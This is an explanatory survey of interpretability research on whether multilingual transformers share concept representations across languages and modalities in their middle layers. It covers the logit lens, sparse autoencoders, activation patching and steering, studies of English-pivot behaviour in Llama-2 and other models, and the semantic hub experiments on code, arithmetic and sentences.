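# Concept features shared across languages and modalities in the middle layers of transformers

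## Layers, sparse features and three meanings of "shared across languages"

A multilingual language model uses one set of weights for English, French, Chinese and often dozens of other languages. When the model is given the same idea in two languages, or as a sentence and as a picture, the numbers it computes internally are partly the same, and this overlap tends to be largest in the middle layers. Researchers have used several methods to measure the overlap, and not all of them measure the same thing.

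The prompt "the opposite of small is" could be completed with "big" or "large" in English, "grand" in its French version and 大 in its Chinese version. The three versions share a meaning but almost no text. A model could work out the answer with separate machinery for each language, or it could work it out once and then find the right word in the language of the prompt. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined whether the company's Claude models run a "French Claude" and a "Chinese Claude" in parallel or have a common core, and found largely a common core for this prompt.

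A model that does the work once for all languages can learn something from English text and use it in Chinese. If the model does the work in English, English grammar and metaphors could influence its answers in every other language. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) gives this concern as a reason to study whether models do so.

### From tokens to a prediction

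Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. The Llama-2 models from Meta have 32,000 of them. For each token the model looks up a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers in the smallest Llama-2. This is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that a transformer (the architecture behind most current language models) keeps at each token position. Every layer computes an update and adds it to the stream. In the notation of Wendler and colleagues:

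$$h_i^{(j)} = h_i^{(j-1)} + f_j\left(h_1^{(j-1)}, \ldots, h_i^{(j-1)}\right)$$

Here $h_i^{(j)}$ is the hidden state, the value of the residual stream at position $i$ after layer $j$. In the update $f_j$, attention first brings in information from earlier positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, processes each position separately. In the French prompt "le contraire de petit est", the position of "est" gets information about "contraire" and "petit" only through attention.

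After the last layer, number $m$, the model multiplies the hidden state by the unembedding, a matrix $U$ with one row for each token in the vocabulary:

$$z = U h_i^{(m)}, \qquad P(t) = \frac{e^{z_t}}{\sum_s e^{z_s}}$$

The score $z_t$ is high when the hidden state points in the same direction as the row for token $t$. The second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities. The highest-scoring tokens should include "big" for the English prompt and 大 for the Chinese prompt.

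The French and Chinese prompts enter the model as different tokens and must produce different output tokens, so the first and last layers have to handle the particular language. What the runs share should be easiest to find in the middle layers, roughly one third to four fifths of the way through, or about layers 27 to 64 of the 80 in Llama-2-70B.

### Sparse dictionaries of features

Nobody can read a hidden state of 4,096 numbers directly. Looking at single neurons is of limited help, because most respond to several unrelated kinds of input. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes one suggested reason: a model may store more concepts than it has dimensions, and so has to spread each concept over many neurons.

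A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rebuilds a hidden state from a few entries of a large dictionary. Qian and Scherrer (2026), in *Language Defaults Before Content*, write it as an encoder followed by a decoder:

$$a(h) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}} h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = \sum_f a_f(h)\, d_f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder computes one number $a_f$ for each dictionary entry, and the function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero. The decoder multiplies each remaining direction $d_f$ by its number and adds up the results. Each entry is a feature: a direction in the model's activations that is active on a recognisable kind of input. A dictionary typically holds tens of thousands of features or more, with at most some hundreds active on any one hidden state. In the basic version, training minimises

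$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \alpha \sum_f a_f(h)$$

where the first term rewards an accurate copy and the second rewards using few features. To find out what a feature stands for, researchers read the passages on which it is most active. One that is active on "small", "petit" and 小 alike is a candidate for a shared feature.

An SAE never reconstructs a model's activations perfectly, and its features don't capture what it misses. Ferrando and colleagues cite an estimate that this error accounts for 1 to 15% of the variance, and evidence that it shifts a model's predictions far more than random noise does. If an SAE's dictionary lacks a shared feature, that is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it too.

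An SAE reconstructs the vector it receives, whereas a cross-layer transcoder takes the residual stream at one layer and approximates the outputs of the MLPs at that layer and all later ones. Because the transcoder's features replace the MLPs' computation, researchers can trace how one feature raises or lowers another's activation and draw these effects for a single prompt as an attribution graph.

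Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda explored transcoders for single MLP layers before Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed the cross-layer method at Anthropic in *Circuit Tracing*. The attribution graphs in *Circuit Tracing* hold attention patterns fixed, so they show which information moved between positions but not why. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows, in a toy model with a known circuit, that a cross-layer transcoder can replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps and still match the model's behaviour. An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, which researchers usually test by changing the features in question and checking whether the output moves as the graph predicts.

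### Reading a hidden state, and changing it

The oldest reading method here is the logit lens, which nostalgebraist introduced in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It applies the unembedding to a hidden state from the middle of the network, as if the remaining layers did not exist:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h^{(j)}) = \text{softmax}\left(U\, \text{norm}(h^{(j)})\right)$$

"Norm" is the rescaling the model applies before its own final prediction. The logit lens can work because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so vectors at different depths tend to stay in roughly the same coordinate system. When Wendler and colleagues had Llama-2-7B translate the French word "fleur" into Chinese, the lens gave "flower" in intermediate layers and 花 at the end.

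They do not always do so. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that for BLOOM and OPT-125M, the top word under the lens was often the input token in more than half the layers. Their remedy, the tuned lens, learns a correction for each layer by matching the model's final prediction. Wendler and colleagues chose not to use it because a lens that learns to predict the final Chinese word would also learn to turn an English-looking state into Chinese, which would hide the effect they were looking for.

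The lens can also output only tokens, which is a bigger problem for studying languages than for other topics. Smallness has no token apart from the words for it in particular languages, so even a perfectly neutral representation of the concept would be decoded as a word in some language. Reading "flower" off a middle layer shows that the hidden state lies nearer to the English word than to the Chinese one, but it doesn't show that the model has translated anything.

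Other methods intervene in the run. Activation patching copies a hidden state, or the output of one component, from one run of a model into another:

$$h^{(j)}(\text{target}) \leftarrow h^{(j)}(\text{source})$$

In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, copying an activation from the run on "Paris is in" into the run on "Rome is in" changes the completion from "Italy" to "France". A successful patch doesn't show which part of the copied vector caused the change. For translation prompts, Qian and Scherrer therefore repeated each patch with a state from an unrelated sentence. If the unrelated state helps just as much, the gain cannot come from the content of the original sentence.

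Steering adds a direction to a hidden state and leaves the rest in place. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025), in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?*, give the recipe for making a text more loving:

$$h^{(j)} \leftarrow h^{(j)} + \gamma v, \qquad v = h^{(j)}(\text{love}) - h^{(j)}(\text{hate})$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength. Patching and steering test whether a model uses what a hidden state contains. A classifier that predicts some property from hidden states cannot do that. High accuracy shows that the information is present, and the later layers may still ignore it.

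### Three claims under one word

Researchers have used "shared", "language-agnostic" and similar terms for at least three different findings:

- (a) The same feature is active on a text and on its translation.
- (b) A representation from a run in one language still does its job inside a run in another.
- (c) The hidden state carries no information about which language the text is in.

With a sparse dictionary, the usual measure of (a) is intersection over union (IoU), the number of features active on both texts divided by the number active on either. If each text activates 100 features and they share 50, the IoU is 50/150, or one third. The IoU should be compared with a baseline from unrelated texts in the same two languages, since some features are active on almost any paragraph.

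Older work, mostly on encoders (models that represent text without generating it), compared whole vectors instead. *Understanding Cross-Lingual Alignment* (Hämmerl, Libovický and Fraser, 2024), a survey of this work, distinguishes weak from strong alignment. In an example from *Multilingual Transformer Encoders* (2022), weak alignment requires only that "fast" be the English word nearest to French "rapide", so the French word "lent" (slow) may be nearer still. Strong alignment also requires "fast" to be nearer than "lent". *Exploring the Relationship between Alignment and Cross-lingual Transfer in Multilingual Transformers* (2023) points out that two languages can therefore score highly on weak alignment while occupying quite separate regions.

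The encoder literature also has a counterpart to (b), in which researchers train a classifier on top of the model with English examples and then run it on another language. Hämmerl and colleagues argue that this can work even when strong alignment does not hold, because the classifier can rely on the part of the vector that matters for the task and give little weight to the part that marks the language.

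Feature overlap and successful transfer often occur together, but neither guarantees the other. A feature may be active on both texts without affecting the answer, and a patch may transfer something for which the dictionary has no good feature. Qian and Scherrer found both mismatches in signals for the output language. Adding a single direction in the intermediate layers switched the output to English, but no set of SAE features reproduced the effect. A later distinction between related target languages was clear in the features, but changing it at the last token did not alter the model's choice of language.

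Claim (c) is far more demanding. Hämmerl and colleagues describe making a language classifier fail as an even stricter goal than strong alignment, and add that a model needs some language-specific information anyway. Each layer receives only the hidden states from the layer before it. If those states contained no information about the language at any position, no later layer could continue the French prompt in French and the Chinese one in Chinese. So in a model that reliably answers in the language of the prompt, (c) is false at every layer when all token positions are considered together. It could still be true at a single position if other positions carry the language information.

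Overlap and transfer are compatible with a perfectly readable language. Schut and colleagues write the hidden states for one fact in English and in Dutch as

$$h(\text{capital of Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{English}}$$

$$h(\text{hoofdstad van Canada}) = h_{\text{Ottawa}} + h_{\text{Dutch}}$$

If this decomposition holds, a feature for Ottawa is active on both prompts, and the Ottawa part of the Dutch state would work equally well in the English run. A classifier can still separate the two prompts using the direction $h_{\text{English}} - h_{\text{Dutch}}$. To test the decomposition, Schut and colleagues mixed the two states in varying proportions. The Ottawa part should remain in any mixture, and accuracy did generally stay between the accuracies for the two languages, though the model tended to answer in English.

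Chang, Tu and Bergen (2022), in *The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations*, had earlier found similar geometry in an encoder, XLM-R. The 88 languages they studied occupy similar subspaces once one subtracts each language's average vector, and adding the difference between two languages' averages made the model predict tokens in the other language. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, report that they can recover the language from every layer of Llama 3.2 1B. This is strong evidence against (c) but leaves (a) and (b) open.

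### Three pictures of the middle layers

One possibility is that the model processes each language separately, using components specific to French for the French prompt in every layer. The French prompt's features should then overlap with those of the Chinese prompt no more than the features of two unrelated texts do, and a hidden state from one run should be of little use in the other.

In a second picture, the model translates into English, solves the problem there and translates back. English words should then appear under the logit lens, and steering vectors from English text should work at least as well as those from the language of the prompt. However, Martins and Dunn, reviewing earlier work, mention a Chinese version of Llama in which Chinese played this part, which suggests that the pivot is the dominant language, the one that makes up most of the training text. The translation would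 also be partial, because in the sentences that Schut and colleagues examined, nouns and verbs often passed through an English form, while small grammatical words such as French "du" and "le" mostly did not.

Wendler and colleagues favour a common concept space that belongs to no language but lies closer to English than to others. On this view, "flower" appears in the middle layers because the concept is near the English word, not because the model translates into English. The space need not be closest to English in every model. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) found that Chinese prompts produced mostly English in the middle-to-upper layers of Llama-2, but a more varied mixture of languages in BLOOM. Each model's mixture was similar whatever the input language, as expected if all languages feed into one space. But Belrose and colleagues found the logit lens unreliable on BLOOM, among other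 models, which weakens any interpretation of its middle layers based on the words they decode to.

Separate processing is the easiest of these to test, because it predicts that transfer between languages will fail. Translation and an English-leaning concept space are much harder to tell apart, since both predict English words in the middle layers and allow English steering vectors to work in French. Schut and colleagues take the better performance of English vectors as evidence for an English-centred space, but English vectors could also perform better because the model represents concepts more cleanly in the language it has seen most. A more telling test is to average a concept's representation over several languages and insert the result. If the middle layers work in English, mixing in French and Chinese should make the representation worse. If they work with concepts, averaging should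 do no harm, and it might help by cancelling out what is specific to each language.

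## Llama-2 and the English words in its middle layers

Prompting a model to translate a question into English before answering often improves the answer. A model might also do something similar unprompted, somewhere between its first and last layers. Wendler and colleagues quote a 2023 news report that assumes the machine "thinks in English" and translates the conversation into Estonian at the last moment. To their knowledge, nobody had yet tested the idea inside a model.

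The tests used Llama-2, where an English pivot should be easy to find if one exists, because English makes up 89.7% of the model's two trillion training tokens. Chinese makes up only 0.13%, but that is still 2.6 billion tokens, enough for the model to handle simple Chinese prompts. Every test was run on all three model sizes, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters and 32, 40 and 80 layers, respectively.

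### Prompts with one right answer

The logit lens gives a probability for each token, and many tokens belong to more than one language. "An", for example, is common in English, French and German text. Wendler and colleagues therefore needed prompts whose next word is obvious and belongs to only one language. They found 139 Chinese words, mostly nouns, that are single tokens in Llama-2's vocabulary and have single-token English translations. They then translated the list into German, French and Russian and dropped every word that begins with the same token as its English counterpart, such as "photographier", which shares "photo" with "photograph". That left 104 German, 56 French and 115 Russian words.

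They put these words into three kinds of prompt:

- Translation: four French words with their Chinese translations ("neige" and 雪, "montagne" and 山 and so on), then "fleur" and an opening quotation mark where the Chinese word should follow.
- Repetition: the same layout, but with each Chinese word simply written twice.
- Cloze: a definition with the defined word blanked out, for instance of something that people give as a gift and that grows in gardens, after two solved examples.

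At every layer $j$ they applied the lens to the last position $n$ of the prompt and read off two numbers, one for the Chinese answer and one for its English equivalent:

$$P(\text{lang} = \ell \mid h_n^{(j)}) = P(x_{n+1} = t_\ell \mid h_n^{(j)})$$

For the "fleur" prompt, $t_\ell$ is 花 for Chinese and "flower" for English. The two probabilities need not add up to one, because the other tokens in the vocabulary take the rest. Where a word can start with several different tokens, the measure adds up their probabilities. The probabilities come from the raw lens, because a tuned one could have hidden any "flower" in the intermediate layers.

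### From "fleur" to 花

In the first half of Llama-2's layers the lens finds no sensible continuation of the "fleur" prompt. Then "flower" comes up, and only near the end does 花 replace it. The averages over 353 prompts for translation into Chinese follow the same course in all three sizes. In the 70B model, Wendler and colleagues divide it into three phases:

| Layers of 80 | Entropy of the lens's prediction | Leading language |
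|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread. With 32,000 tokens the maximum is about 15 bits, so 14 bits is close to a random guess. At 1 or 2 bits, as in the English phase, a handful of tokens hold nearly all the probability. The probability of the word in the input language stays at zero throughout, even though that word, "fleur", appears in the prompt a few tokens earlier.

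The same order of events appeared when the output language was German, French or Russian, and also in Mistral-7B, which is outside the Llama family. Llama-2-7B translated into Estonian much less reliably, but English words still came first.

The repetition task is the exception, because the Chinese word rises together with the English one or even before it, though English still comes first for German, French and Russian. English is surprising here at all, since the model only has to copy a word. Wendler and colleagues suggest that the model must first understand that the task is copying, and that it does this in the part of the network that lies close to English. They point to tokenisation to explain the Chinese exception. All the Chinese test words are single tokens, compared with 55% of the French, 43% of the German and 13% of the Russian ones, and the detour through English seems shorter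 when a language has a single token for the word.

Tokenisation may play some part in the English phase, but it cannot be the main reason for it. In the paper's appendix, only one of the 99 Estonian words is a single token, yet Estonian behaves like Chinese in the copying task and overtakes English in the intermediate layers. Single tokens are not enough to prevent the English phase either, since the same 139 Chinese words go through it in the cloze task.

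### The case for a concept space

So far the results look like translation. Wendler and colleagues drew a different conclusion because of a second measurement, which concerns how much of the hidden state has anything to do with output words at all. A hidden state in the 70B model has 8,192 dimensions, and a part of it that is at right angles to all the token vectors has no effect on the lens. Later layers can still use that part. The researchers measured the share that does point towards tokens and called it token energy:

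$$E(h)^2 = \frac{\text{mean}_t \, \cos^2(h, u_t)}{\text{mean}_{s,t} \, \cos^2(u_s, u_t)}$$

Here $u_t$ is the row of the unembedding matrix for token $t$. The numerator is high when the hidden state $h$ points along the directions that tokens occupy, and the denominator scales the result so that $E^2$ averages 1 for the token vectors themselves.

During translation into Chinese, $E$ stays near 20% up to about layer 70, then climbs to 30% as the Chinese word becomes dominant. It does not climb at layer 41, when the English word becomes dominant, as one would expect if the model wrote out "flower" in the middle layers the way it later writes out 花. The researchers suggest that the middle layers hold the concept, the context and the instruction to answer in Chinese, and that most of this information is irrelevant to the next token. In their view, "flower" gets a high score because the concept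 lies nearer to the English word than to the Chinese one, and the last ten layers then discard what the output does not need and turn the concept into a Chinese word.

"Do Llamas Work in English?" illustrates the hidden state's path through the layers with a globe. The token vectors lie on the equator, with English on one side and Chinese on the other. The hidden state starts at the north pole, far from both. It moves down towards the concept of a flower, which is closer to the English word than to the Chinese one, and then along the equator to the Chinese side. English is still a pivot in this picture, but "in a semantic, rather than a purely lexical, sense".

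Token energy rises at about layer 70, not at layer 41, and this timing is better evidence for a concept space than the low energy before the rise. Low energy shows that most of the hidden state does not point towards output words, but it does not show what that part contains. A model that really did translate would also have low token energy, because it would need to store the context and the target language as well.

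In a map of the distances between hidden states and tokens, the English tokens form one cluster and the Chinese tokens another, and each prompt's hidden states pass through the English cluster before reaching the Chinese one. Middle-layer states thus seem to lie close to English tokens in general, as well as to the correct English word. Nearness to a concept would explain why a state is close to "flower", but it doesn't obviously explain why the state is also close to unrelated English words.

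### Whole sentences and steering

Single-word answers are an unusual task for a language model. Schut and colleagues had four models write whole sentences in French, German, Dutch and Mandarin, and concluded in favour of an English-centred space. By their count, Aya-23-35B was trained on 23 languages, Llama-3.1-70B on eight, Mixtral-8x22B on five and Gemma-2-27B on English alone. Each model wrote 720 sentences, and for every word the researchers checked whether its English equivalent appeared among the tokens the lens decoded.

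For Mandarin, an English word appeared for 71% of the words in Gemma, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama and 41% in Aya. Models trained on more languages thus tended to use less English internally, although Mixtral and Llama differed despite both having plenty of French and German in their training data. These percentages are not directly comparable with the curves for Llama-2, because they count an English word even if it did not outweigh the alternatives. Some matches are also uninformative because the word is the same in both languages, as with "water" in Dutch and English. In one Dutch sentence about growing food, "growing" appeared several tokens before the model wrote "kweken", which suggests that the model may plan ahead in English.

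Their steering experiment doesn't depend on the lens. They chose 72 words, such as "animal" and "thermodynamics", and wrote ten example sentences and ten open-ended prompts for each word in all five languages. From the example sentences they computed a topic vector, meant to make a model write about a topic such as animals. A language vector pushed the model towards the desired output language. A trial succeeded if the output contained the target word and did not collapse into stuttering or nonsense.

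English topic vectors generally worked best, even when compared with vectors made from the output language. Schut and colleagues argue that in a truly universal space, vectors from all languages should work about equally well. This assumes that ten French sentences specify a concept as precisely as ten English ones. The vectors for one concept in different languages also pointed in fairly similar directions, especially in the early middle layers, and part of the remaining difference came from the language of the sentences. These results fit a common space biased towards English, close to what Wendler and colleagues proposed.

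Schut and colleagues offer two ways to reconcile the findings. A model may encode a concept in several forms and use only some of them when it writes, or a task with one correct token may work differently from free writing. Their strongest evidence that the model doesn't work purely in English is that small grammatical words mostly skip the English stage. A model that translated whole sentences from English would have to produce those words in English too.

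### Models trained on Japanese

If English appears in the middle layers because it dominates the training text, a model trained on a different mix of languages should produce different words there. *Beyond English-Centric LLMs* (Zhong, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) tested this on three models, each with 13 billion parameters and 40 layers. Swallow is a Llama-2 model trained further on 100 billion tokens, 90% of them Japanese. LLM-jp was trained from scratch on 300 billion tokens, half English and half Japanese.

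The test set had 166 words, chosen so that the Japanese and Chinese forms differ, as in 原則 and 原则 ("principle"). Many of them take more than one token, so the researchers fed in the correct tokens one at a time and multiplied the lens's probabilities at a given layer:

$$P(x_1, \ldots, x_n) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n$$

The words that came up before the final answer depended on both the model and the output language:

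| Model | Japanese output | French output | Chinese output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | English | English | English |
| Swallow | English and Japanese | both, English ahead | both, English ahead |
| LLM-jp | mostly Japanese | English ahead of Japanese | Japanese ahead of English |

LLM-jp is the most informative of the three. Half of its training text was English, yet English words are nearly absent from its middle layers when it repeats Japanese words or fills in Japanese blanks. When the output is French or Chinese, neither of which was a main training language, the middle layers favour whichever of the model's two main languages is more similar to the output language. This variation could well occur if hidden states combine a concept with information about the target language, whereas a fixed pivot would stay the same.

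The comparison is imperfect because the models' vocabularies also differ. Llama-2 has 32,000 tokens, Swallow 43,176 and LLM-jp 96,867, so the Japanese models may favour Japanese partly because their vocabularies contain more Japanese tokens.

In *What Language Do Non-English-Centric Large Language Models Think in?*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025) extended the cloze test to eight models that specialise in Japanese, Chinese, French or Arabic. Models trained first mainly on English and later on another language still relied mostly on English, while those trained on a balanced mix from the start mostly used the language they specialise in. The French model Lucie was an exception, possibly because some of the English test words are also French words.

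An English-looking middle layer would matter most if it changed the content of an answer. Zhong, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *What Language Do Japanese-specialized Large Language Models Think in?*, asked Llama-2 in Japanese in which month the school term starts in Japan. The lens gave "September", the usual American answer, then "April", then "nine", and finally 四, "four", for the fourth month. The correct month first appeared as an English word, so English wording alone cannot explain the wrong answer. It may reflect how often the training text mentions American schools. In the paper's larger test of 49 questions about "our country", the English-centred models again tended towards American answers in the middle layers. When asked in Japanese for the official language of "our country", Llama-2 gave English as its final answer.

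### Objections to the logit lens

All the evidence from decoded words depends on the lens, which has drawn several criticisms. Shani and Basirat (2025) point out in *Language Dominance in Multilingual Large Language Models* that training fits the unembedding only to final hidden states. Middle layers may therefore use different coordinates. For this reason, *The Latin Substrate* (2026), a study of how models choose between scripts, uses the lens only on the last ten layers.

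In layers 1 to 40 of Llama-2, the lens may fail to find an answer because the answer is stored in other coordinates, so the failure is poor evidence that the model has not yet computed one. The objection weakens the evidence for English words much less, because mismatched coordinates would normally produce noise. They would be very unlikely to produce the correct English noun, with high confidence, for prompt after prompt.

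The later layers could still change whether "flower" or 花 ranks higher. In Swallow, Zhong and colleagues averaged the change in the hidden state between layers 26 and 40 over 30 pairs of English and Japanese words. Adding this average vector at layer 26 changed the top words from English to Japanese. They interpret the vector as language identity, separate from meaning. It could equally be a constant offset that the later layers apply and the lens leaves out, in which case the state at layer 26 looks English only because the offset is missing. The Jacobian lens, a refinement from 2026, corrects for the average effect of the later layers.

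Frequent English tokens may also have an advantage in the unembedding itself. Because "flower" appears far more often than 花 in the training data, its output vector may match the concept more closely. The advantage would have to be specific to the concept, since a general preference for common tokens would bring up "the" rather than "flower". Wendler and colleagues include such an advantage in their globe, where English tokens have the stronger concept component. The lean towards English would then lie at least partly in the output vectors, and even a neutral hidden state would decode as English. The steering results are the best evidence against this explanation, since they don't involve decoding the middle layers, but they have the problem of unequal precision described above.

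Shani and Basirat avoided the vocabulary altogether. For each layer they described the hidden states of each language by a Gaussian distribution with its own mean $\mu_\ell$ and covariance $\Sigma_\ell$, and then asked which language's distribution a given state most resembles:

$$P(\ell \mid h) = \frac{\mathcal{N}(h; \mu_\ell, \Sigma_\ell)}{\sum_k \mathcal{N}(h; \mu_k, \Sigma_k)}$$

If models translated everything into English, many hidden states for French or Arabic text should fall within the distribution of English states. In mGPT and BLOOM, two small models with 24 layers, the languages did overlap more in the middle layers, but most states still fell within their own language's distribution, and the rest fell within Hindi's somewhat more often than within any other. This is evidence against complete translation into English in those two models, but weak evidence about Llama-2, whose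 training text contained a far larger share of English. It also doesn't rule out a tendency towards English, because a hidden state can lie among the French ones and still have "flower" as its nearest noun.

### Repeating the test in 2026

*Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut, 2026) applied both kinds of measurement to the same hidden states. It first repeated the copying, cloze and translation tasks on three models. In translation between languages other than English, Llama-2-7B again gave English words a high probability. The effect was weaker in Aya-23-8B and weakest in Apertus-8B, the most multilingual of the three.

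The next experiment used exam-style questions in ten languages other than English, and each model wrote short continuations from its intermediate layers. The raw lens produced much more English than in the word tasks. The tuned lens and the Gaussian method mostly produced the language of the question, and the difference from the raw lens was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama-3.1. At every stage of training for OLMo-2 and Apertus, the lens and the Gaussian method showed little agreement. Instruction tuning, which usually relies on data that is less multilingual, hardly changed the amount of English.

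The disagreement between the two lenses is more troubling, because both measure which words a state is nearest to. The raw lens may overstate the presence of English for the reasons above, while the tuned lens may understate it because its training pulls every layer towards the final output, a concern Bayazit and colleagues share. They conclude that they cannot tell from their data which method is right, because there is no known true answer to compare with. They also did not intervene in the models.

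Other recent work shows a similar split. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, found that the internal predictions of models built for long reasoning develop similarly across languages and broadly follow the English pattern. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) compared Qwen-3 with Swallow and another Japanese model at the first token of their written reasoning. Qwen-3's predictions shifted to English at an earlier layer than those of the other two models, but the test could not distinguish Japanese tokens from Chinese ones, and the study treats the lens as only suggestive. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* disputes the claim that models think in English and reports a small core of parameters used for all languages.

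Patching experiments suggest another source for the English words. In Gemma 3 4B, Qian and Scherrer found a push towards English output that arises one layer before the content. This push is just as strong when the patched state comes from an unrelated sentence. Some of the English in the middle layers may therefore be a default choice of output language, which the model later overrides, and have little to do with where its concepts lie.

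## The semantic hub experiments on languages, code, arithmetic, images and sound

A photo of a duck, a recording of quacking and the word "duck" have even less in common on the surface than an English sentence and its Chinese translation. Some models accept all of these as input, and if their middle layers hold concepts, the three duck inputs should have similar representations there. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on human languages, arithmetic, code, images and sound in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*.

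The name "semantic hub" comes from neuroscience. According to MIT's *Like human brains, large language models reason about diverse data* (2025), neuroscientists believe that the brain's anterior temporal lobe is a hub that combines information about meaning, with "spokes" connecting it to areas for vision, touch and other senses. In a transformer, the first and last layers would be the spokes and the middle layers the hub. Zhaofeng Wu, the lead author, suggests that training favours this arrangement because a model then need not store each fact separately for every language. The brain is only an analogy here, and none of the experiments compares models with brains.

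### Two inequalities

Let $M(w)$ be the hidden state in some layer after the model has processed an input $w$. Suppose that $w_1$ and $w_2$ mean the same thing in two languages or data types, and that $u_2$ is an unrelated input of the same type as $w_2$. The hypothesis predicts that in the middle layers

$$\text{sim}\left(M(w_1), M(w_2)\right) > \text{sim}\left(M(w_1), M(u_2)\right)$$

where sim is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. This similarity test is easier to pass than weak alignment, because the translation only has to be nearer than a random sentence.

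The other prediction concerns models with a dominant language:

$$\text{sim}\left(M(w), u_{\text{dom}}\right) > \text{sim}\left(M(w), u_{\text{in}}\right)$$

Here $u_{\text{dom}}$ and $u_{\text{in}}$ are the rows of the unembedding matrix for the next word in the dominant language and the input language. After the Chinese for "this paper is so hard to", the hidden state of an English-dominant model should be closer to the row for "write" than to the row for 写. Wu and colleagues use the logit lens for this dominant-language test, so it has all the lens's weaknesses. The similarity test doesn't need a vocabulary, but it can't show whether the shared space is biased towards English.

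### Translations, Baichuan-2 and BLOOM

For the similarity test on languages, Wu and colleagues took 5,260 pairs of English and Chinese sentences from professionally translated news text and ran them through four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters: the English-dominant Llama-2 and Llama-3, the Chinese-dominant Baichuan-2, and BLOOM, which has no dominant language. They added "This represents" or its Chinese equivalent after each sentence and compared the hidden states at the last token.

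The raw similarity between translations exceeded 0.8 in some layers. The researchers then subtracted the average similarity of non-matching pairs in the same layer. The difference was largest in the middle layers, at roughly 0.25, and also appeared in BLOOM. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) also compared parallel and non-parallel sentences and found the widest gap in the middle layers.

The similarity between English paraphrases is a useful baseline for these numbers. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026), the similarity between translations changed across the layers in almost the same way as the similarity between English paraphrases, and was slightly higher.

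The dominant-language test used 1,000 passages from Chinese Wikipedia. In the early layers, neither the next Chinese word nor its English translation scored better than chance under the lens. From layer 17 to 31 of Llama-3's 32 layers, the English word scored well above the Chinese one. The English phase that Wendler and colleagues found in Llama-2 therefore also occurs in ordinary text. But the sample leans towards short, common words, because the next token had to be a whole Chinese word with a dictionary translation. In 今天是开心的一天 ("today is a happy day"), Llama-3 splits the word for "happy" into two tokens, so that word did not qualify.

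To cover all words, Wu and colleagues also estimated how strongly each token $t$ indicates a language $\ell$ from its frequency in web text, and weighted this by the lens's probabilities:

$$P(\ell \mid h) \propto \sum_t P(\ell \mid t)\, P_{\text{lens}}(t \mid h)$$

The results are averages over 10,000 English and Chinese sentences. In the Llama models, English led in the intermediate layers even when the input was Chinese. In Baichuan-2, Chinese led in the intermediate layers when the input was English, and English led only at the end. The pivot is therefore the model's dominant language, which agrees with the results for models trained on Japanese.

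BLOOM had no clear leading language in its intermediate layers. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann, 2026) reports that its training text covers 46 languages and is about 70% non-English. This makes BLOOM the most informative of the four models for distinguishing a shared representation from an English one. In Llama, translations could have similar representations because the model converts everything into English. BLOOM also represents translations similarly, but with no visible language to convert them into, so a shared space does not seem to require a dominant language.

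The evidence that BLOOM shares representations across languages is stronger than the evidence that it has no latent language. The nearest tokens were mostly symbols without a clear meaning, but the logit lens is unreliable on BLOOM, so the model could lean towards some language without the lens showing it. The similarity test avoids this problem, and Holmström and colleagues also found sharing in BLOOM by measuring how often a token's five nearest neighbours come from other languages. On a scale from 0 to 1, BLOOM-7.1B scored 0.40, compared with 0.15 for OPT-6.7B, a model trained almost entirely on English.

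### Arithmetic, code and sentence structure

Digits and number words allow a test that ordinary translations don't, because two expressions can have the same value without containing the same numbers. Wu and colleagues compared expressions in digits with expressions in English words and sorted the pairs into three groups:

- exact translations, such as "5+3" and "five plus three" (1,123 pairs)
- different expressions with the same value, such as "5+3" and "two plus six" (13,293 pairs)
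- expressions with different values (1,247,836 pairs)

Exact translations were the most similar, but this proves little, since "5" and "five" already have similar vectors when they enter the model. Pairs with the same value were also more similar than pairs with different values, which suggests that the hidden state reflects the result of the sum. Part of this gap may come from the size of the numbers, because the numbers in a sum that equals 8 are usually much smaller than those in a sum that equals 90. Comparing sums that equal 8 with sums that equal 7 or 9 would be a stricter test.

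English words were less dominant for arithmetic than for Chinese text. When Llama-2 and Llama-3 had to complete an equation such as "8=5+", the lens gave "three" and "3" similar probabilities until about layer 25, after which the digit was more probable. This result does not satisfy the inequality, which requires the English word to be more probable than the digit.

For code, exact English equivalents are hard to find, so Wu and colleagues applied only the dominant-language test. At 6,923 commas inside Python lists, such as the last one in "[1.0, 2.0,", Llama-2's hidden states in the middle layers were closer to "and" than to the next token of the program. "Or" and "not", which are also Python keywords, scored lower, so general familiarity with code cannot explain the preference for "and". They also tested 540 arguments of Python functions. In a call to `range(start, end)`, a programmer writes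 actual values in place of "start" and "end". Up to the middle layers, the hidden state was usually closer to the argument's name than to its value, and it moved to the value only in the final layers. This shows that the model represents the role of the next value, but it is weaker evidence for translation into English, because the argument names also appear in the Python text that models train on.

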